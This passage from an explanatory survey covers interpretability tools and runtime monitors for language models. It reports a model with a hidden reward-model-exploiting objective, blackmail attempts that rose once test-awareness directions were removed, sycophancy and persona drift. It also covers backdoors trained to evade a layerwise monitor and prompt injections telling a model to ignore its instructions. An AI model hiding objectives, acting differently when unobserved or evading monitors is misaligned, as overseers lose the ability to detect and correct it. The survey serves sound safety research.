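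The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just notice odd habits. Without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found a reference to reward-model bias.

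Even with this improvement, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, whose weights contained knowledge of the invented study, so it may have partly recalled the study instead of reading it from the activation. Such recall would still help an auditor find the motive, but it would be weaker evidence that the motive was active during a particular reply. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, it often found the study almost at once, and the NLA gave no further benefit. When it could also search data from later stages, it mostly searched the later data, and the NLA raised its success rate.

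### Why accurate reconstruction can reward a false sentence

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild an activation, even if they are false. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for Korean history and one for royal courts, and a passage about court politics produces (0.8, 0.6). From the cautious description "Korean history", the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2), a squared error of 0.16. From "mentions King Jungjong", it produces (0.8, 0.5), a squared error of 0.01. The second description earns a higher reward even if the passage never mentions that king.

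Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this kind of mistake. Their NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text named a particular chronicle. The researchers deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most on average, but deleting false claims related to the subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

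Claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often correct than those that appeared once. These patterns can help a reader decide which claims to trust, but the evidence for them comes only from claims about the text, which could be checked against the original. They may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for using an NLA.

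A verbalizer may also guess, by inferring the context from the activation and then writing what a model would plausibly think in that situation. The practice stage may encourage this, because Opus 4.5 wrote the first summaries by imagining a model's thoughts from the text alone. The researchers acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

The third danger is that the two models develop a private code. Only the reconstructor has to understand the description, so the models could start passing information through word order or punctuation that means nothing to a human reader. In some early experiments without the practice stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To test the finished NLAs, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning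 of the words.

Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

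The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward instead of directly promoting certain outputs. This supports the part of the description about the reward but leaves the other sentences untested. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

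The compute that NLAs require limits how much an auditor can check. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens of output. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. NLAs therefore suit the close study of a few suspicious passages better than continuous monitoring. They might also miss information that a model holds but cannot express in words, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor.

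### The J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also turns activations into words, but it doesn't need a second language model to write them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) uses it to look for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's "France" pattern, described at the start, is one of these states.

The method measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token t and at every later token t′. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. The researchers averaged the tables over token positions and a thousand prompts:

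J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h, a program multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own final steps, which turn a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the model's final matrix, and softmax converts its output into probabilities. The readout is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the final steps directly to h, but it works less well in earlier layers.

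Averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from an effect that occurs in only some contexts. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another, so its average effect is zero. A direction that raises the score by 2 in both prompts has an average effect of 2, so it contributes to the readout for "spider".

Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the states formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's state accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

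### Swapping one unspoken word for another

The J-space is small but has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the state's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

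Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then computed the number of legs, and that the swap did not work simply because the "ant" direction already contained the answer 6.

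The researchers also tested whether changing other parts of the state had the same effect. They built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and the rate fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. These swaps are much better evidence of what the model's answer depended on than a probe, which may find information that the model never uses.

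As the "France" example suggests, the same direction can serve many purposes. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in several kinds of question. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swap failed mostly where the original word had been weak in the J-space, as number words often were.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on the blackmail scenario. As Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails about the affair, the readout included "leverage", "scandal", "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for words associated with artificial scenarios and reran the test, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. This links the model's recognition of the test to its behaviour, which the NLA measurements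 did not do. The model still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

In a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one in the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication question. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

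### What the J-lens leaves unread

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. It shows "prompt injection" as two words, and it may miss an idea that has no short name. The readout also has no grammar, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Neither "blackmail" in a list nor an active feature for concealment shows whether the model is planning such an act. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

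A larger gap is that some processing does not pass through the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, its J-space contained "Spanish". After the researchers swapped this for "French", the model answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information it used for writing was outside the J-space. The researchers warn that a sufficiently practised form of misconduct might also bypass the J-space, in which case an empty readout would not rule it out.

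Written reasoning can partly replace the J-space. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token took away much of Sonnet 4.5's ability to solve maths problems without writing out the steps. The model did considerably better when it could write them out. A monitor that reads only the J-space could therefore miss reasoning that the model does in its text instead.

Outsiders have begun to examine the method. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a community article, also reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, caution that the J-space holds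 fewer separate ideas than the 25 or so directions active at once, because several words may describe the same thing. They estimate one or two coherent ideas per layer. A list such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" is therefore best read as a sign of one topic, not three separate thoughts.

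## Following the state through layers, tokens and time

A probe score or a J-lens list describes one state. To find out when an answer formed, or whether a long conversation is changing how a model behaves, an observer has to follow the state as it changes. This trajectory can run along any of four axes.

| Axis | What happens between two states | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, at one token | The next layer adds its output | How deep in the network does the answer appear? |
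| Tokens, in one reply | The model processes one more token | At which word did the model start to represent a refusal? |
| Turns, in a conversation | The user and the model each write a message | Is the model moving away from its usual character? |
| Time steps, in a recurrent network or robot | A new input updates the state | What does the system remember, and for how long? |

States from the same layer share coordinates, so an observer can compare them directly. Different layers may represent the same feature differently, which makes the state harder to follow across layers. To follow the state over time in a conversation, researchers usually average the activations over each reply to get one state per turn. This smooths out differences between words but can hide a brief change. With a robot, each movement also alters what the sensors record next. A sudden change in the robot's state may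 come from its own computation or from someone moving the cup it was reaching for, so the observer needs the sensor record too.

### Many neurons as one point

Most methods for studying trajectories come from neuroscience. If an experimenter records 100 neurons at once, their 100 activity levels are the coordinates of one point in a 100-dimensional space, and the point moves as the activity changes. Nobody can picture that space, so the experimenter uses principal component analysis to find a few directions that capture most of the movement.

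Suppose two neurons fire at these rates at four moments: (1, 3), (3, 1), (7, 9) and (9, 7). The mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it leaves (−4, −2), (−2, −4), (2, 4) and (4, 2). These points vary most along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the first principal component. Their positions along it are −4.2, −4.2, 4.2 and 4.2, with a variance of 18. Along the second component, (1, −1)/√2, the positions are −1.4, 1.4, −1.4 and 1.4, with a variance of 2. The first component therefore accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the variance.

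A plot of the first component alone shows one jump, between the second and third moments, and misses the two occasions when the neurons swapped rates. Two-dimensional plots of large networks distort distances in the same way. If two states are 3 units apart on the plot and 4 units apart in the directions it leaves out, the real distance is 5. Projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so states that look close on the plot may be far apart. The omitted directions may also matter more than their variance suggests. The J-space, for example, held less than a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations but had a large effect on its answers.

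### Fitting a model of the dynamics

Principal component analysis ignores the order of the data in time, so shuffling the four moments in the example would give the same components. It also works poorly with the noise in brain recordings, where a neuron firing 20 times a second produces no spikes in about 82% of 10-millisecond intervals. Neuroscientists traditionally average over many repeated trials, which removes the noise but also whatever was particular to each trial.

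Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, instead fitted a latent dynamical model, which explains the recordings by a small hidden system that evolves according to its own rules. Their hidden system is a recurrent network called the generator. Leaving out constant terms, its equations are

gₜ = RNN(gₜ₋₁, uₜ)

fₜ = W gₜ

rₜ = exp(V fₜ)

Here g is the generator's state, f is a short list of factors that summarise the population, and r contains one firing rate per neuron. The model treats the recorded spikes as random draws at those rates. Because a few factors must account for all the neurons, noise in any one neuron has little effect on the trajectory.

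Another network, the encoder, reads the whole trial forwards and backwards to estimate the generator's starting state. A controller supplies the input u when the generator cannot produce the data by itself, so a large u suggests that something outside the recorded neurons disturbed them at that moment. Training raises the probability of the recorded spikes and penalises starting states and inputs that are far from a simple default. Without these penalties, the model could learn to copy the recording. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which runs LFADS as one of its benchmark methods, adds coordinated dropout, which corrupts a random part of the input and scores the reconstruction only on that part, so copying no longer works.

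As designed, LFADS is better suited to analyzing recorded trials than to live monitoring, because its encoder needs data from the end of a trial to estimate the state at the start.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

An engineer who has trained a recurrent network already knows its exact update rule, but not how the rule performs the task. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for fixed points, the states at which the network stops moving. If the state x changes at the rate F(x), half its squared speed is

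q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖²

A program starts from states the network visits during use and adjusts x to reduce q. If q reaches zero, x is a fixed point. If q is very small but not zero, x is a slow point, which can be nearly as informative.

Their two-dimensional example is

F(x₁, x₂) = ((1 − x₁²)x₂, x₁/2 − x₂)

The velocity at (0.5, 0.5) is (0.375, −0.25), and q is about 0.10. The velocity is zero at (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0). The first two points are attractors, so nearby states move towards them. The third is a saddle, which states approach along one direction and leave along another, towards one of the attractors. Running the network would reveal the attractors but almost never the saddle.

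Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test what a saddle did, they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit. The state came closer to the saddle each time, until a strong enough pulse carried it over to the other memory. A plot of the first three principal components showed all eight memories, but the pulses pushed the state in directions outside that plot, so the researchers had to use an input direction as one axis to see how a switch began.

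In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The researchers found roughly 500 fixed points, which lay along a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position along the line is a running total of the evidence, like the complaint score in the soup example.

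The researchers could also calculate how long the network remembers a word. Near a fixed point, the update is approximately linear, and a disturbance in a given direction shrinks by a factor λ at every word. Its time constant is

τ = 1 / |ln λ|

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (λ ≈ 0.999), and the next two had time constants of about 100 (λ ≈ 0.99). After 175 words, the length of an average Yelp review, the slowest direction keeps 84% of a disturbance and the other two each keep 17%. The network can therefore carry an opinion from the first sentence to the last, but little else. The same mechanism appeared in four kinds of recurrent network and on three datasets.

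*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) points out that the theorem behind this approximation does not cover certain borderline fixed points. A line of states that neither grow nor decay comes close to that case. This gap does not seem to have caused major problems in practice, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that their linear version predicted the network's next state with little error.

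### A provisional answer at every layer

Fixed-point analysis works because a recurrent network applies the same rule at every step. Each layer of a transformer computes something different, so researchers follow a quantity that they can read at every layer, the model's provisional prediction of the next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads it with the J-lens formula, leaving out J_ℓ:

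scores = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

With the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, the top word might be "the" at layer 8, "city" at layer 16 and "Paris" from layer 24 on. In GPT-2, the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

The logit lens fails on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token at more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some words until the very end of the network. These failures arise partly because later layers add a vector with a nonzero average, which the lens leaves out, and partly because the coordinates shift from layer to layer. A change in the lens's prediction may therefore reflect a change of coordinates rather than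 a change in what the model is about to output.

Their tuned lens corrects this with a learned matrix A and constant b for each layer:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training matches these scores as closely as possible to the model's final probabilities p by reducing Σ p ln(p/q), where q is the lens's probability for each word. If the model gives two words 0.8 and 0.2 and the lens gives each 0.5, this error is 0.19. Training doesn't use the correct next word, so learning facts that the model lacks would not reduce the error. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better. When Belrose and colleagues removed directions that the lens depended on from one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the model (rank correlation 0.89).

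The sequence of predictions can contain information that the final answer does not. When Belrose and colleagues gave models worked examples with wrong answers, the lens's accuracy in three models peaked a little under halfway through the network, then fell to chance at the last layer. The models had apparently computed something close to the right answer before later layers replaced it with an imitation of the bad examples. Prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, is another useful measure. On all 11 tasks listed, the model tended to learn questions with greater depth later in training, though the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.66.

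The tuned lens can miss intermediate steps because its target is the final output. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite the J-lens's developers, who observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead". On the question about the animal that spins webs, a tuned lens might show "8" at a layer where the J-lens shows "spider". Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that the places where a behaviour is most visible are not always where an intervention changes it most. The tuned lens's extra training does not always help, either. In *LatentLens* (2026), which studied the tokens that represent images, the tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens on one pair of models and worse on three.

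### Persona vectors

Tracking state across layers and tokens covers a single reply, but a model's character may change over many turns. Measuring that change requires a direction for the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced such directions, called persona vectors, in summer 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

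From that description, a language model writes pairs of opposing instructions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives a set for "evil", in which one instruction is to show malice and the other is to be ethical and helpful. The monitored model answers the same questions under both instructions, and a second model grades how strongly each reply shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, kept only the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored below 50. The program averages the activations over each reply and, as with the refusal score, subtracts the average for the non-altruistic replies from the average for the altruistic ones to get the persona vector v. To follow the trait through a conversation, the observer projects the average activations of each new reply onto v. If v is (0.6, 0.8),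 replies with average states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) score 0.6, 1.4 and 2.8.

There is causal evidence that such directions affect behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) added vectors for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Compared with a vector built specifically against sycophancy, the best of these worked 68% as well on a Gemma model and 98% as well on a Qwen model. The paper did not test whether the models kept their general abilities.

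A persona vector can measure less of a trait than its name suggests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that different ways of eliciting a persona bring out different facets of it. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which used two small Llama models, examples of sycophancy fell into two groups, and detectors trained on one group did poorly on the other. A sycophancy score might therefore stay flat while the model flatters the user in a way the vector does not cover.

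### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant its developers trained. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and gave 1,200 replies per role. Principal component analysis of the average states gave a very similar first component in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and the default assistant at the other. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average state minus the average over the roles.

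To measure drift, the researchers had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The monitored models stayed in the assistant's range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

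The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, although "drift" suggests a slow slide with its own momentum. In Lu and colleagues' data, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The position moves steadily in one direction when the user's messages do, and it can also come back. In one conversation, Qwen adopted the role of an insider-trading broker, and a series of practical how-to questions later brought its state back to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time, after consistently complying with earlier ones.

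A model that has left the assistant's range is more likely to behave badly, but far from certain to. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Its position on the axis after the first turn correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. The axis is best used as a warning that the model has left its usual character.

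The researchers tested the axis causally by limiting how far the state could move along it. Their method, activation capping, replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, with a length of 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and h·v is 2, the formula adds 3v. If h·v is 7, it changes nothing. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed conversations in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions and Llama had endorsed a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, and with exactly the same user messages, neither did so.

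This is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, though it comes only from tests on three open, non-frontier models with simulated users. The axis also covers a small part of the state. All the persona components together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary replies.

### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong variables

Lu and colleagues could intervene on the model's own activations. When a neuroscientist instead fits a hidden system to a recording, as in LFADS, the fitted variables may reproduce the recording and still be the wrong ones.

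Suppose a brain circuit has two hidden variables. One of them, a, halves at every step, and the other, b, stays constant. Two electrodes record a + b and a − b. A rival model might treat the electrode readings themselves as the hidden variables, c and d, with the rule

cₜ₊₁ = 0.75cₜ − 0.25dₜ

dₜ₊₁ = −0.25cₜ + 0.75dₜ

The rival model reproduces every recording perfectly, but it describes two variables that influence each other, although the real variables are independent. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

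Stimulation can distinguish the two models. If the experimenter forces a to a chosen value, b is unaffected, and the readings at both electrodes still depend on b's earlier value. In the rival model, the pulse has to set c, d or both. Whichever it sets would no longer depend on the past, and the recordings would contradict that.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. Under certain conditions, a model fitted to data with interventions can recover the true hidden variables, apart from their order, scale and zero point. For every pair of variables, some intervention must act on one and not the other, and it must override the influence of that variable's past instead of just nudging the variable. The model must also be flexible enough. Earlier theory covered only linear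 dynamics, which cannot describe a system with two stable states, such as one that settles on either of two decisions.

Tolle and colleagues tested this on simulated circuits, where they knew the right answer. A nonlinear model recovered the hidden variables of a two-state system little better than chance without interventions, and almost perfectly with about 600. The usual measure of success, how well the model reconstructs recordings it has just read, stayed close to its maximum throughout. Natural language autoencoders had a similar weakness, since false claims could improve their reconstructions.

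Rollout accuracy is a more revealing measure. The researchers give the model only the starting state and the planned stimulation, let it run without further recordings, and compare its predictions with what happened. In the simulations, rollout accuracy closely tracked how well the model recovered the true variables, and an experimenter can compute it without knowing those variables. An engineer could apply the same test to a low-dimensional model of an artificial network, where it is easy to set an activation exactly. In the simulations, varying the strength of the stimulation pulses helped most and irregular timing also helped, while identical pulses at regular intervals did worst.

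In recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex, the nonlinear model's biggest advantage over a linear one was in predicting rollouts after stimulation. In data from one epilepsy patient, the two models reconstructed activity equally well for the stimulation sites they had trained on, but the nonlinear model predicted rollouts better. At a site neither had trained on, its predictions correlated 0.71 with the real responses, against 0.37 for the linear model. That site was only 3.5 mm from a trained one, and the theory does not cover untrained sites. Better prediction went with correct recovery of the hidden variables in the simulations, but it does not prove recovery in these two brains, where the true variables are unknown. Electrical stimulation of real tissue may also not remove the influence of the past as completely as the proof requires.

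## Detecting abnormal trajectories

Persona vectors and the assistant axis measure movement along directions that researchers chose in advance. An anomaly detector needs no chosen direction. It compares new activity with records of the system in normal operation and gives a high score to anything that differs enough. It could therefore catch a kind of misconduct that nobody has described or labelled, but it could also flag a harmless conversation in a language that is rare in those records, such as Welsh. The detector is a separate program, so its results don't show whether a model can notice anomalies in its own state.

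### From normal runs to an alarm

Suppose a company wants to monitor a coding agent. It records a few thousand normal runs on the kinds of task the agent will do once deployed, and splits them into two sets. It then chooses what to measure at each step, such as the state at one layer, the change from each layer to the next, or a lens's provisional answers. It uses the first set to fit a reference, a statistical description of the normal measurements. Each new step gets an anomaly score based on how far its measurements lie from this reference.

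The company uses the second set to choose the threshold. If it can tolerate alarms on 5% of normal runs, it scores the second set and picks the threshold that 5% of those runs exceed. It can't use the first set, because the reference was fitted to those runs and they lie closer to it than new runs will. A developer with too few runs to split can use leave-one-out calibration instead, which means refitting the reference without one run, scoring that run, and repeating for every run.

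A threshold chosen for single steps would cause far too many false alarms over a whole run, because each step is another chance for one. The rate for a whole run is hard to calculate because scores at neighbouring steps are usually correlated. The simplest solution is to take the highest score in each recorded normal run and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima. About 5% of normal runs will then cause an alarm regardless of how the steps are correlated, as long as new runs resemble the recorded ones and are about as long.

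### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but a system's measurements usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the normal measurements. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together.

Suppose two measurements each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. Along the diagonal through (2, 2), the normal variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Along the diagonal through (2, −2), it is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation in its direction gives

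D(2, 2) = 2.83 / √1.9 ≈ 2.1

D(2, −2) = 2.83 / √0.1 ≈ 8.9

Checking the measurements one at a time would miss the difference, because each is two standard deviations from its mean in both cases.

The formula breaks down when there are too few normal examples. The covariance matrix of a state with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million different entries. With only 200 examples, the estimated variance is zero in most directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Covariance shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix that has equal variances and no correlations:

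Σ(shrunk) = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI

S is the covariance matrix estimated from the sample, m is its average variance, and I is the identity matrix. Ledoit and Wolf's widely used method calculates a suitable ρ from the data. Suppose a small sample shows a correlation of 0.99 when the true value is 0.9. The point (0.3, −0.3) should score about 1.3, but it scores 4.2 with this estimate. With ρ = 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.89 and the score returns to about 1.3.

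### Several kinds of normal

A single mean and covariance matrix describe one cloud of points. If half the normal runs are in English and half in French, the states may form two clouds, with the overall mean in the empty space between them. A state at that mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no normal run came near it.

The local outlier factor compares a point with its nearest neighbours instead. Roughly, it is

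LOF(x) ≈ (average distance from x to its nearest neighbours) / (average distance from those neighbours to their own)

If a new state is 6 units from its 20 nearest neighbours, and they are typically 2 units from theirs, its score is about 3. In a looser cloud, where neighbours are typically 6 units apart, the same state would score about 1, which is normal. The full definition also sets a minimum distance, because very small distances would make the ratio unstable. The drawback is that the detector has to store the normal examples and search them for every new state.

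### Small changes that last

Taking the highest score in a run works for sudden failures but can miss a small change that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the anomaly score at step t, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the sum S passes 5. A single score of 4 raises S from 0 to 3.5, and normal scores then bring it back down. If the average score rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, S grows by about 0.5 per step and sets off the alarm after about 10 steps on average. A fixed threshold of 3 on single scores would take about 44 steps on average to detect the same change.

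If normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the faster CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 930 steps compared with one every 740 for the fixed threshold. Real scores rarely meet those conditions, so a developer should measure the false alarm rate on whole recorded runs.

### Monitors for language models

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, follow the last token of a prompt through the layers. They look for three threats: backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or other material that the model processes. The monitor measures what each layer adds to the residual stream:

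δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

For every coordinate of δ_ℓ, the program subtracts the normal mean and divides by the normal standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score. This is a Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between coordinates, because 200 normal examples are too few to estimate them for thousands of coordinates. The program then rescales the layer scores and combines them using a second Mahalanobis distance. There are only 28 to 48 scores, one per layer, so this distance can include the correlations between layers, estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. If the result exceeds the threshold, the user gets a fixed safe reply. The check runs before the model writes anything and changes throughput by less than 0.1%.

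For the backdoor tests, the researchers fine-tuned four models with seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours (refusing and expressing negative sentiment), for a total of 56 combinations. They tested the other threats on the original models.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers missed | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Clean prompts flagged in the backdoor tests | 12.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |
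| Role-play jailbreaks (DAN) flagged | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak flagged | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Injected text instructions flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious code injected among other code flagged | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

The first row excludes two backdoored models on which detection failed, one version of Llama-3 and one of Qwen2.5-14B. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama-3 and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. CleanGen was the best alternative on Llama-3 and missed only 1.3%, but it runs a second, trusted model alongside the first and needs twice the GPU memory. It missed 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma.

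The main weakness is the false-positive rate. Min and colleagues aimed for 10%, already too high for rare attacks, and got 12.5% to 22% across the three threats. They attribute the excess to the small number of calibration examples. Their leave-one-out step may also contribute, because it refits only the final combination of layers. Each example still contributes to the means and standard deviations used for its own layer scores, which would make normal examples look slightly too normal and the threshold slightly too low.

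The researchers also trained backdoors in Llama-3 to evade the monitor by adding its score to the training loss. Mild pressure made no difference. Under the strongest pressure, the monitor missed 76.5% of inputs with one kind of trigger, and 16.5% and 4% of inputs with two others. When it read only one layer, it missed at least 90% for all three, so reading every layer makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

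Pettyjohn and colleagues instead tracked models' provisional answers to multiple-choice questions, using larger models to repeat an experiment by Belrose and colleagues. At each layer, they used a tuned lens, which translates the state into a prediction, to get the log-probability of every answer option. Attacked prompts contained an inserted sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They fitted a local outlier factor with 20 neighbours to half of the clean prompts, then tested whether it scored attacked prompts higher than the remaining clean ones.

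On five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the average AUROC was 0.997 for GPT-2 and for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On the other five tasks, the average, calculated from the reported averages, was about 0.67 for GPT-2 and 0.79 and 0.78 for the two Llama models. Detection was weakest on questions that test knowledge or logic. For the largest model, AUROC was 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, both sets of science questions.

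The attack itself worked on that model, changing the answer to the planted option every time in the median task. Detection may have been weak because provisional answers to hard questions vary a lot even on clean prompts, so a forced answer stands out less. The tuned lens was not clearly better than the untrained logit lens. Over all ten tasks, it did better on the largest model (0.889 against 0.862) but worse on the 8-billion-parameter one (0.893 against 0.920).

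### Monitors for robots

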